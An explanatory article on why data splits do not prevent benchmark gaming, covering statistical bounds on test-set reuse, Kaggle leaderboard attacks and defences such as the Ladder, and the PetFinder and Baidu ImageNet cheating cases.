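# Why Train, Validation and Test Splits Do Not Stop Benchmark Gaming

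## What a train, validation and test split guarantees

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It can do very well on those examples and badly on others, like a pupil who has memorised last year's answers. Developers therefore hold some examples back and score the finished model on those. They usually divide the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and much of what the field knows about its progress comes from test set scores.

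A benchmark is a shared test set with an agreed metric that developers from different places use to score their models. Benchmark gaming is raising a benchmark score, deliberately or not, in ways that do not improve the ability the benchmark's makers set out to measure. Splitting the data protects a score against this only while the test set has no influence on which models people build, tune or report. One careful team can meet that condition, but thousands of teams competing on a public benchmark mostly cannot.

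### The three sets

Suppose a company wants to build a spam filter, and its staff have labelled 50,000 messages by hand. The company shuffles the messages and puts 30,000 in the training set, 10,000 in the validation set and 10,000 in the test set.

A training program uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an email into a verdict (in a simple filter, one weight for each word). It adjusts these numbers until most verdicts on the 30,000 messages are right. The developers have to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. To find good values, the developers train perhaps twenty versions with different hyperparameters, score them all on the validation set and keep the best one.

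That best validation score is slightly too high. The winner of the twenty versions won partly because it happens to suit these particular 10,000 messages, and some of its lead would disappear on others. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech classify a dataset by its use, so any dataset that affects the choice of model is a validation set, whatever its label, and its estimate tends to be optimistic. The developers therefore keep a separate test set, which they use only once, after they have made every choice, and they report the result.

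*Datasets*, part of Google's introductory course, describes a spam filter that reaches 99% precision on both the training set and the test set, meaning that 99% of the messages it flags are spam. The developers had forgotten to remove duplicates before splitting the data, so the test set contained copies of spam from the training set. Google also warns that validation and test sets "wear out" with repeated use, even in a well-run project, and recommends collecting fresh data.

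### The guarantee for models fixed in advance

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when a test score is a sound estimate of a model's expected error, which is its average error over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. The test examples must be independent of the models under test, they must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there must be enough of them.

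The guarantee covers only data from the same source. If spammers change their wording next year, the filter's accuracy may fall even without overfitting. A difference between two data sources that changes scores in this way is called a distribution shift, and no split of the old data protects against it.

How many examples are enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. For one model and n test examples,

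P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n),

where true accuracy means accuracy over the whole source. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 that is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the spam filter scores 96.0% on its 10,000 test messages, its true accuracy lies between 94.6% and 97.4%, unless the draw of messages was of a kind that happens at most one time in twenty. The inequality holds for a model of any size or design. This is a large part of its appeal, since nobody needs a theory of how the model works in order to test it.

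Scoring several models raises the chance that at least one score is badly off. The simplest correction, the union bound, adds up the chances of error for each score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, shows that for k models scored on n examples, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 examples, the margin at 95% confidence is √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or about 2.3 points, for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Because the margin grows only as √(log k / n), a test set can score a very large number of models before the scores become unreliable, under the bound's assumptions.

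Even these margins are wider than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, a model that is right half the time. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a tighter bound for ImageNet, a benchmark for naming the objects in photographs, using 50,000 images and models with 75.6% accuracy. With 95% probability, 257,397 such models could all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 550 models for the same margin and probability.

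The guarantee is looser when the test set is small. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* describes a developer with 100 test items, on which a rival method gets 68% and the developer's own method gets 64%. The developer then notices a setting that could be changed. With 100 items, the margin for a single model is 13.6 points, so the four-point gap was already weak evidence that the rival method was better. Suppose the developer prepares ten variants, each with a true accuracy of 64%, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them beats 68% is then about 85%. The union bound still covers this case, with a margin of about 17 points, because the developer prepared all ten variants before seeing any of their scores.

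### When the next model depends on earlier scores

Developers seldom use the test set only once. A developer scores the spam filter at 94.0%, changes how it handles short messages, sees 94.3% and keeps the change. Another change lowers the score to 93.9%, so the developer drops it. Each decision depends partly on chance features of the 10,000 test messages, and after a hundred such decisions the filter fits those features rather well, even though nobody has trained on the messages or looked at their labels.

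Hoeffding's inequality works because test examples that have nothing to do with the model behave like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Blum and Hardt write the developer's procedure as a function A, so that model t is

f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where the f's are the earlier models and the R's their scores. The scores came from the test sample. Model t is therefore itself a function of that sample, its results on the sample are no longer independent tosses, and the inequality does not apply to it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) places the break at the moment a team changes its model on the basis of a score it has seen.

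Adaptive reuse means choosing the next model based on earlier scores on the same test set. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from this reuse and disappears on fresh data from the same source.

A weaker guarantee survives. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, obtain it by counting every model that the developer might have ended up with. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values. Each possible first score may lead to a different second model, each possible pair of scores to a different third model, and so on, which makes (n + 1)^(k−1) candidates for model k. This enormous list does not depend on how the test data turned out, so the union bound applies to all of it at once. The margin then grows roughly as √(k·log n / n), with k standing where log k stood before. For a test set of 10,000 examples the two formulas give these margins:

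| Models scored | 95% margin in points, all models fixed in advance | 95% margin in points, each model may depend on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 68 |

A margin of 68 points rules out almost nothing. The right-hand column shows the worst case and does not predict how much error ordinary developers will cause, although Hardt and Recht describe a strategy that uses only scores and whose error does grow as √(k/n). A benchmark's error falls somewhere between the two columns, depending on how people used it, and only fresh data can show where.

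Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called this problem "training on the testing data" and remarked that it often goes unnoticed until somebody obtains new test samples. In a later textbook, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advise keeping the test set in a vault until the analysis is over.

### One test set, thousands of teams

Restricting access to the test set works well for a private project. A company building a spam filter, for example, owns its test messages, can count how often anyone has scored a model on them, and can label another 10,000 when repeated use makes the old ones unreliable. If the test score overstates how well the filter works, the company will find out when spam reaches its customers' inboxes.

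A public benchmark has no owner who restricts access to its test set. Hardt and Recht estimate that evaluations on popular test sets number in the tens of thousands. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each of those papers rests on many unpublished runs. Hardt writes that statisticians prescribed keeping test data in a locked vault, but machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use.

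A team can follow the single-use rule and still break the independence condition, because it usually starts from a design in a paper that drew attention for its score on the same test set. The k in the formulas is then the number of models that the whole field has scored, which nobody knows. Organisers sometimes withhold the official test labels to prevent this, but researchers then tend to tune on the validation set and report their final score on it too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) notes this practice for ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE.

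### From punch cards to shareholder meetings

None of this mattered much when benchmarks were small. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits handwritten by 50 people and stored them on punch cards, so that laboratories could compare character recognition methods on the same data. Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport* that Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they ran it on their own data. Bledsoe asked for the cards, fitted his method to 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may have been the first train-test split. Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies of the data were ever distributed.

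The American government institutionalised shared evaluation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent heavily on AI projects in the 1960s with few results. When it returned to the field in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne insisted on precisely defined tasks, common data and numerical scores, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a neutral examiner. Funders no longer had to rely on a laboratory's own account of its progress. Researchers complained at first about two tests a year, but later, according to a recollection that Hardt and Recht quote, they were evaluating themselves every hour.

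In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental firm, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. According to Orr and Kang, about 40,000 teams formed, and Netflix kept a private test set so that they could not tailor their models to the public one. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

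After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, technology companies began competing too. Google launched its Gemini models with results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best score yet on 30 of them. Hardt observes that chief executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks for language models regularly appearing and being beaten. A developer that outscores its rivals gains prestige, money or users. This competitive pressure is far greater than any felt by Highleyman's correspondents, who received their data on punch cards.

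### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once governments used them for control. Applied to benchmarks, the law covers more than adaptive reuse, because a developer under competitive pressure also has reason to train on material that resembles the test, or to try many versions and publish the best score.

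Hardt accepts nearly all of the case against benchmarks but thinks it misses something. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed by the statisticians' rules, yet a decade of progress in image recognition relied on them. Hardt (2025) treats this as a scientific puzzle in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and his essay for the Max Planck Institute gives the core of his answer. Models from the ImageNet years largely keep their ranking from one dataset to another, even though their accuracy figures do not carry over, even to a similar dataset.

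A leaderboard can rank models correctly even when their scores are wrong. Each model's test score is its true accuracy plus some inflation. Any inflation makes the score wrong, but the order of two models is wrong only if the weaker model's inflation exceeds the stronger's by more than the true gap between them. For example, if model A has a true accuracy of 80% and model B has 77%, and adaptive reuse has added four points to both, the leaderboard shows 84% and 81%, and A is still first. If B's developers also trained on some leaked test questions, and B's inflation is eight points, B leads with 85% to A's 84%.

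Sampling noise also affects a comparison between two models less than their separate margins of error suggest. The models answer the same questions, so the difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If both models were 80% accurate and their errors were independent, exactly one model would be right on 32% of questions. On a 10,000-question test, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores would then be about 1.1 percentage points. If exactly one model were right on only 10% of questions, the margin would be about 0.6 points.

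Which of the two errors matters depends on who is using the number. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes the builder, who wants to know which of two designs is better, from the outsider, who must decide whether a system is good enough to use. The builder can tolerate a wrong level as long as the direction of the difference is right, and a misreading wastes perhaps one training run. The outsider needs the level itself to be right, and if it is wrong, the people who bear the consequences had no part in the measurement.

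Koyejo does not take the direction for granted either. Rankings survived a change to fresh images, but that is evidence only about fresh images. Rankings can still fail when some developers train harder for the test task than others, when a model scores points without doing the task, or at saturation, when the top models' scores are too close for the benchmark to separate them. Hardt has a similar reservation about language models, because outsiders can neither see nor control their training data, and a worse model may score higher simply because it was better prepared for the test.

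## Kaggle leaderboards: how repeated scores leak a hidden test set

Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions in which hundreds or thousands of teams score their models on the same hidden answers. It keeps a second set of hidden answers for the final ranking. The difference between a team's two scores shows how much the team overfitted to the set it could query. This overfitting is hard to measure on a benchmark with only one test set.

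### Two scores for each submission

In the classic format, contestants download a labelled training set and test examples whose labels Kaggle hides. They submit predicted labels for all the test examples. Kaggle splits the hidden labels at random into a public part and a private part, and does not tell contestants which examples belong to which. It scores every submission on both parts but shows only the public score, on a leaderboard that ranks teams by their best result so far. After the deadline it releases the private scores, which alone decide who wins. In a contest on predicting the quality of photos, for example, Kaggle used 3,600 of the 12,000 hidden labels for the public leaderboard and the other 8,400 for the final ranking.

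The public part of the hidden test set works as a validation set, because teams use it to choose between versions of their models. Only the private part is a test set in the strict sense. Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit and rounds the scores, usually to five decimal places. Even so, contestants regularly complain on its forums about overfitting to the public leaderboard.

### Sixty per cent accuracy from coin tosses

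A contestant can climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data at all. Blum and Hardt call their method for doing this the boosting attack. Suppose a contest asks whether each of 30,000 emails is spam, and 10,000 of the hidden labels form the public part. The attack then has four steps:

1. The contestant tosses a coin for every email and submits the resulting list of labels. Its expected accuracy is 50%, but chance typically moves the public score by about half a percentage point, so the list might get 50.4% or 49.7%.
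2. The contestant does this 1,000 times and notes the scores.
3. Wherever a list scored below 50%, the contestant flips it, so that every "spam" becomes "not spam" and the reverse. A list that scored 49.7% would now score 50.3%.
4. For each email, the contestant takes the majority verdict of the 1,000 lists, and submits the result.

After the flipping, every list is at least slightly better than chance on the public emails. Its average lead over 50% is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 points, because 0.8 is the average size of a standard normal variable when its sign does not matter. Each list therefore casts a vote on each public email that is right with a probability of about 50.4%. Of 1,000 votes on one email, about 504 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right whenever the number of correct votes exceeds 500, which happens with probability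 Φ(4/16), or about 60%. Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For k lists and n public labels, the general formula is

public accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n)).

Accuracy on the 20,000 private emails stays at 50%. Their labels did not affect any score the contestant saw, so the votes on them are still random guesses. The contestant does not need to know which emails are public, because the vote improves accuracy only on emails whose labels affected those scores.

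The majority vote gains far more than picking the luckiest list would. With 10,000 public labels, the expected results are:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list, public part | Majority vote, public part | Majority vote, private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The contestant could have written down the first 1,000 lists before seeing any score, and their scores stay within the 2.3-point error that the union bound allows for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Only the last list depends on earlier scores, and its score differs from its true accuracy by ten points. A single adaptive step is enough to push the error past the bound if it combines information from many earlier scores.

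Blum and Hardt's original version throws away the lists that score below half instead of flipping them. That wastes half the information, and the same calculation then gives about 57%. The code Hardt (2017) published with *Climbing a shaky ladder* flips those lists.

Rounding the scores hardly helps, because the attack works as long as the published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n. Rounding to five decimal places would stop it only if the public part had more than ten billion labels. Limiting submissions is more effective. At five a day, 1,000 submissions would take 200 days, and few contests last that long. A contestant could go faster by using several accounts, but that usually breaks the rules.

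Some metrics reveal more per submission than accuracy does. Many contests use log loss, which scores predicted probabilities instead of plain labels and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A contestant can choose the probabilities for a few examples so that each possible combination of true labels would produce a different score, then use the score to work out the labels. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) used this method to reach a perfect score in a real contest on cervical cancer screening, and ranked fourth of 848 on its first-stage leaderboard. The contest's rules made that stage mostly informational, so the rank did not win the contest.

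### Leaderboards that publish fewer scores

An organiser can make these attacks harder by publishing less. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm compares each new submission with the team's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step η, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, and the team learns only that the submission did not improve by more than η.

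The guarantee rests on counting. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a team can climb at most about 1/η steps, however many submissions it makes. To reconstruct everything a team has learned, one needs only a list of the submissions that reached a new step and the score each received. For k submissions this takes about (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits. The number of models the team might have ended up with is therefore far smaller than when every score is public, and the union bound can cover them all. Choosing the best step size gives an error of order

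(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

With 10,000 public labels, 1,000 submissions and a step size η of five points, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives the Ladder a 95% margin of about 16 points, compared with 68 points for a leaderboard that publishes every score. With a million submissions, the Ladder's margin grows only to about 19 points.

This guarantee covers less than an ordinary test score would. It ensures only that the best score so far is close to the true accuracy of the best model so far, and does not cover the other submissions. That is enough for a leaderboard, and the narrower aim makes the guarantee possible. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) recounts that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions if the person asking knows the true distribution and wants to cause errors. The proof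 relies on standard assumptions from cryptography.

An error of sixteen points is still too large for a contest whose leaders may differ by a fraction of a point. Ignoring constants and logarithms, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that reducing the error to one point would take a million labelled examples. Few organisers have that many, and those who do might help contestants more by adding them to the training set. The same paper notes that a contestant with unlimited accounts can defeat the Ladder by using a new one for each submission, because a new account has no best score to beat. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each team, a method that does not depend on who owns an account.

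These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt built a version that sets its own step size by testing whether a new submission beats the old best by more than the typical noise in the difference between them. They adapted the boosting attack to keep only the lists that set a new record, then ran it against this version with 4,000 public labels. The bias was no larger than expected from the best of k random lists. Each record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so k random submissions set only about log k records, which gives the attacker little to combine.

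They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo quality contest through the Ladder. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with two of the top ten changing places on the private leaderboard and three on the public one. Withholding most of the scores would therefore have reduced the accuracy of that contest's ranking very little.

More sophisticated attacks work even though the Ladder does not publish a new score for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who tracks which input variable caused the latest jump in the published score. The experiment used shuffled labels, so no variable could truly predict them. But all ten variables the attacker collected matched the public labels by chance, and a model built on them strongly overfitted the leaderboard.

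In Hardt's attack, the attacker deliberately misclassifies many easy examples at first, then corrects a few more in each submission. These corrections raise the score just enough for the Ladder to publish a new one, which also shows how well a random guess did on the hard examples. Hardt proves that any leaderboard whose published scores stay close to the measured ones has a worst-case error of at least about n^(−1/3), no better than the Ladder's.

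His randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise both to the comparison with the old best score and to any score it publishes. Its error falls as n^(−0.4), again ignoring logarithms. By the same rough estimate as before, an error of one point would take 100,000 examples instead of a million, whereas models fixed in advance would need about 10,000. In Hardt's simulations, noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score mostly neutralised the attack. In the spam contest, that much noise would be about 1.5 points, and an attack using 1,000 random lists would reach about 53% instead of 60%. The noise would also hide small real improvements from contestants.

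Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for more than leaderboards. An analyst may explore the training set freely but can query the held-back data only through a program called Thresholdout. If a model's accuracy on the held-back data is close to its accuracy on the training set, Thresholdout only confirms the match, which reveals a single bit. If the two differ, the model has overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the held-back accuracy with a calibrated amount of noise added.

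The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing anybody's record. It keeps any single example from changing an answer much, so an analyst cannot fit a model to the quirks of single examples, even by combining many answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, provided that the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. The budget therefore shrinks mainly when the analyst overfits.

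Google Research recommends the Ladder over the reusable holdout for leaderboards because the Ladder is more accurate there. Google Research also argues that telling data scientists to stop adapting to their results will not work, so the tools have to make adapting safe. Researchers have since given AI agents a version of the Ladder that returns one bit.

### When a leaderboard has many winners

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on which model is best. Modern benchmarks often report separate scores for areas such as coding, translation and safety, and their users weigh these differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this lets an attacker recover much of the information the Ladder withholds.

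Suppose the leading model scores 80 on coding and 60 on translation, and a new one scores 70 and 65. The new model's average is lower, so a leaderboard with a single ranking publishes nothing. But the new model is the best so far for a user who cares mainly about translation, and a leaderboard that serves this user has to reveal something about it. With more criteria, many more submissions can be the best so far for some user. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the maximum number of times this can happen by a clear margin. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

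Their theorem describes how large the test set must be to keep every such ranking accurate through k adaptive submissions. With a fixed number of criteria, the size needs to grow only as log k, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the size has to grow as √k, whatever method the leaderboard uses. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard hides all the scores and reveals only which model is approximately best. Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, the Frontier Ladder, which publishes noisy results only for a model that clearly improves on the earlier ones under some weighting. It achieves the log k growth when there are few criteria.

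They tested the danger on saved results from four benchmarks for large language models. Their attack built thousands of routers, which sent each question to one of two existing models at random, and combined the promising ones by majority vote, as in the boosting attack. Under single-ranking feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

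The attacker had 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. In the table, the score gap is the largest difference between the leaderboard's best published result and the best result on held-out questions, at the 90th percentile of 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap in points, single ranking | Score gap in points, several criteria | False winners, single ranking | False winners, several criteria |
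|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. Requiring a clear margin before publishing reduced false winners but did not eliminate them. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut them to 8.4% with a single ranking, but only to 66.8% with several criteria.

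Since the routers were random, none of this apparent progress was real. Real developers try ideas they expect to work, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness. Their result does limit the explanation that many leaderboards have a good record because people respond mainly to clear improvements, roughly as the Ladder would make them. Evidence from contests with a single score is not enough to determine what happens on a benchmark with ten scores.

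### What happened in 120 competitions

For contests with a single score, the evidence is reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used Kaggle's own records to look for adaptive overfitting in 120 competitions. All were classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. Accuracy was the metric in 34 of them, and the rest used four other metrics, including log loss.

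For the accuracy contests, their main measure is

mean accuracy difference = average over all submissions of (public accuracy − private accuracy).

If teams had adapted to quirks of the public examples, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. Kaggle normally assigns test examples to the public and private parts at random, so distribution shift should not affect the comparison. It may affect studies that collect a fresh test set years later, because the new set may differ from the old one in other ways.

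In most of the accuracy contests, the mean difference lay between −2 and +2 points, and the values were spread about evenly around zero, a pattern that chance alone would produce. When Roelofs and colleagues plotted private against public accuracy for every submission, the points lay close to the diagonal in all but one contest. Teams that rose on the public leaderboard generally rose on the private one too.

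The researchers also looked separately at the best 10% of submissions by public score, because an average over all submissions could hide overfitting at the top, where teams have adapted most. Among the four largest accuracy contests, public and private scores still matched closely in two and differed by about one point in the other two. In one of those, a contest on insurance purchases with 24,532 submissions, the public scores were higher, as overfitting would predict. In the other, on recognising spoken words, the private scores were higher.

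Ordinary contestants behave very differently from the attacker, as that speech contest shows. On average, they did not inflate their public scores, even though the contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. In a two-class contest of that size, an attacker who controlled all the submissions could have reached about 99% on the public part by taking a majority vote of the random submissions that scored above chance.

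A stricter test found signs of possible adaptive overfitting. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often randomly dividing its mistakes between the two parts would produce a gap as large as the real one. Only one of the four largest contests came near the pattern expected from chance. In all four, unexpectedly large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, which is the order adaptive overfitting would produce. However, many teams use the same software and make similar mistakes, which also causes clusters of unusual gaps, and a test set of nearly 200,000 examples makes even a tiny gap statistically significant. It seems most likely that some adaptive overfitting occurred but rarely changed scores by more than a point.

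Five accuracy contests had much larger gaps, and all five had faults in their data:

- The worst case was a contest on detecting the surface under a robot, whose organisers confirmed that the public and private parts did not come from the same distribution.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples but only seven human subjects, so the examples were far from independent.
- One contest had a public part of only 90 examples.
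- Two had private parts of 209 and 100 examples.

Adaptive overfitting should make the gap grow among the very best submissions, but in these five contests it shrank. Roelofs and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the data rather than to the contestants. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say a firm recommendation needs wider study. They found similar results in contests with other metrics, but Kaggle's records lacked the detail needed to separate overfitting from noise.

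They conclude that distribution shift may now be a more pressing problem than reuse, and question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. That doubt goes further than the evidence, because all 120 contests already limited reuse in the way that matters most, by deciding the winner on data that nobody could query.

Three features of the design protected the final ranking. The organisers held the private labels, so contestants could not train on or tune to them unless the labels leaked. Kaggle revealed the private scores only once, and only after the deadline for entries, so no entry could depend on a private score. Together, these features restored the condition for the union bound. If 2,000 teams each enter one model and the private part has 10,000 labels, then with 95% confidence every final score lies within 2.4 percentage points of that model's true accuracy.

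Splitting the test set into public and private parts also changes contestants' incentives. A team that overfits the public leaderboard ranks higher for a few weeks but may choose the wrong model for the final ranking. Developers don't face this risk on a public benchmark with no private part, so the Kaggle results cannot show how competitive pressure affects such benchmarks.

An accurate final score does not always identify the best team. In the photo quality contest, Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the public leader with the next nine submissions, and could distinguish it from only two of them after correcting for the number of comparisons. Rankings often change when Kaggle reveals the private scores, and Roelofs and colleagues note that noise alone can reorder teams whose models are almost equally good.

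### Test answers on the web

The private part of the test set protects a contest only while its answers stay secret. In 2019 PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, asked contestants to predict from a pet's online profile how quickly it would be adopted. PetFinder.my (2019) reported that 2,000 teams had competed for three months and that the best had won a total of RM 100,000. The site planned to use the winning models to help shelters write better profiles.

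The winning team, BestPetting, scored 0.912 out of 1.0 and received the first prize of $10,000. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how the cheating was discovered nine months later. Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had come sixth, volunteered to build the winning models into PetFinder's website. While working through BestPetting's code, he found that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or PetFinder, and had hidden them in encoded form inside the program.

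The code looked up the true answer for only about one pet in ten, to keep the score believable. Layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process" disguised the lookup. Minixhofer calculated that the model would have scored about 0.43 without the stolen answers and finished around 100th.

Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020 and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible, who had held its highest rank, Grandmaster. By January 10 he had lost both the rank and his job, according to a note that his employer, the software company H2O.ai, added to Bhutani's *Takeaways from the World's largest Kaggle Grandmaster Panel* (2019). He apologised and said he would return the prize. He wrote that his motive was "never about the money but rather about the Kaggle points", so competitive pressure evidently can exist without a commercial product.

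The leaderboard's statistics would not have revealed this. A team that holds the answers to both parts of a test set raises both scores together, so the gap between them, which Roelofs and colleagues measured, stays near zero. Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout would have helped, because the team did not get the answers through the scores. Somebody outside the team exposed the cheat by reading the code. According to Vice, the rules required an open-source licence but did not oblige winners to publish anything, so Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to require all winning solutions to be public.

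Test answers can also leak without anyone stealing them, even when the organisers are careful. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, list cases from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In one on detecting artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files class by class, so the timestamps revealed the labels. They had also generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny but detectable trace. In a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and included a graph of it.

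### The case for competitions

Sculley and colleagues nevertheless argue that competitions are the best standard available, above all for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. These systems are trained on much of the internet, and every major language model the Kaggle team tested had detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it over a network to a model, which would mean that no published benchmark can stay reliable.

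A competition avoids the problem by testing everyone at once. The questions are new to all the models during scoring, and a later leak matters much less. Contestants can submit their models as code, which Kaggle runs on machines with no network access, so the questions never reach a developer's servers.

The strongest designs use answers that do not exist until after the deadline. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that nobody had yet determined, and the organisers scored the entries months later against newly published laboratory results. The Konwinski Prize, a contest for programs that repair software, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on bugs that people had reported in the meantime. Contestants could not have scraped the answers to either contest from the web, as BestPetting did, because the answers did not yet exist.

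Kaggle employees wrote the paper, which gives them an interest in the conclusion, but they do answer some objections, including that a deadline excludes good models that arrive late. They reply that combining the submissions to a finished contest has brought little or no improvement over the top entries, which suggests that contestants had already extracted nearly everything the data could offer. This evidence covers only methods that existed at the time. A model released six months later needs either a new contest or a score on questions that may have leaked.

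Sculley and colleagues accept this drawback. They would replace the fixed benchmark with a steady supply of new contests, giving up exact reproducibility and treating each result as a measurement at one point in time. A buyer who wants to compare this year's model with last year's would then have to run both on the same new questions, and the older model may no longer be available.

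## ImageNet: a decade of reuse, fresh test sets and Baidu's extra submissions

Researchers scored new models on the same ImageNet photographs for about a decade, whereas a Kaggle contest ends at its deadline. The organisers of ImageNet's annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, released about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 labelled validation images. They kept the labels of 100,000 test images secret, so teams had to upload their guesses to the organisers' server to get a test score. The usual metric was top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a model's five guesses was right.

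ImageNet's test server did not hold back part of the test set for final scoring, as Kaggle does. Teams published the scores it returned, and the main protection against adaptive reuse was a limit of two submissions a week.

### Baidu's record

In early 2015, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese search company Baidu were competing for the lowest error on this server, outside the annual contest. In February, Microsoft reported 4.94% and Google 4.82%. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) then described a Baidu system that reached 4.58%, and presented this as a record and as better than human performance, which an earlier study had put at 5.1% error.

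Baidu reported the new figure on May 11, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). Three days later the organisers noticed irregular activity on the server. On May 19 ImageNet (2015) announced that one group, which it did not name, had got round the weekly submission limit by creating several accounts. On June 2 it identified the group as a Baidu team. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The total was roughly four times the 48 or so submissions that the limit allowed over those 24 weeks.

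The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others'. They also asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months, a request that AIwire and other media reported as a ban. Baidu first apologised for a mistake. In June it said it had dismissed a team leader who had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu's statement did not name him, but VentureBeat identified him as Ren Wu, the lead author of *Deep Image*.

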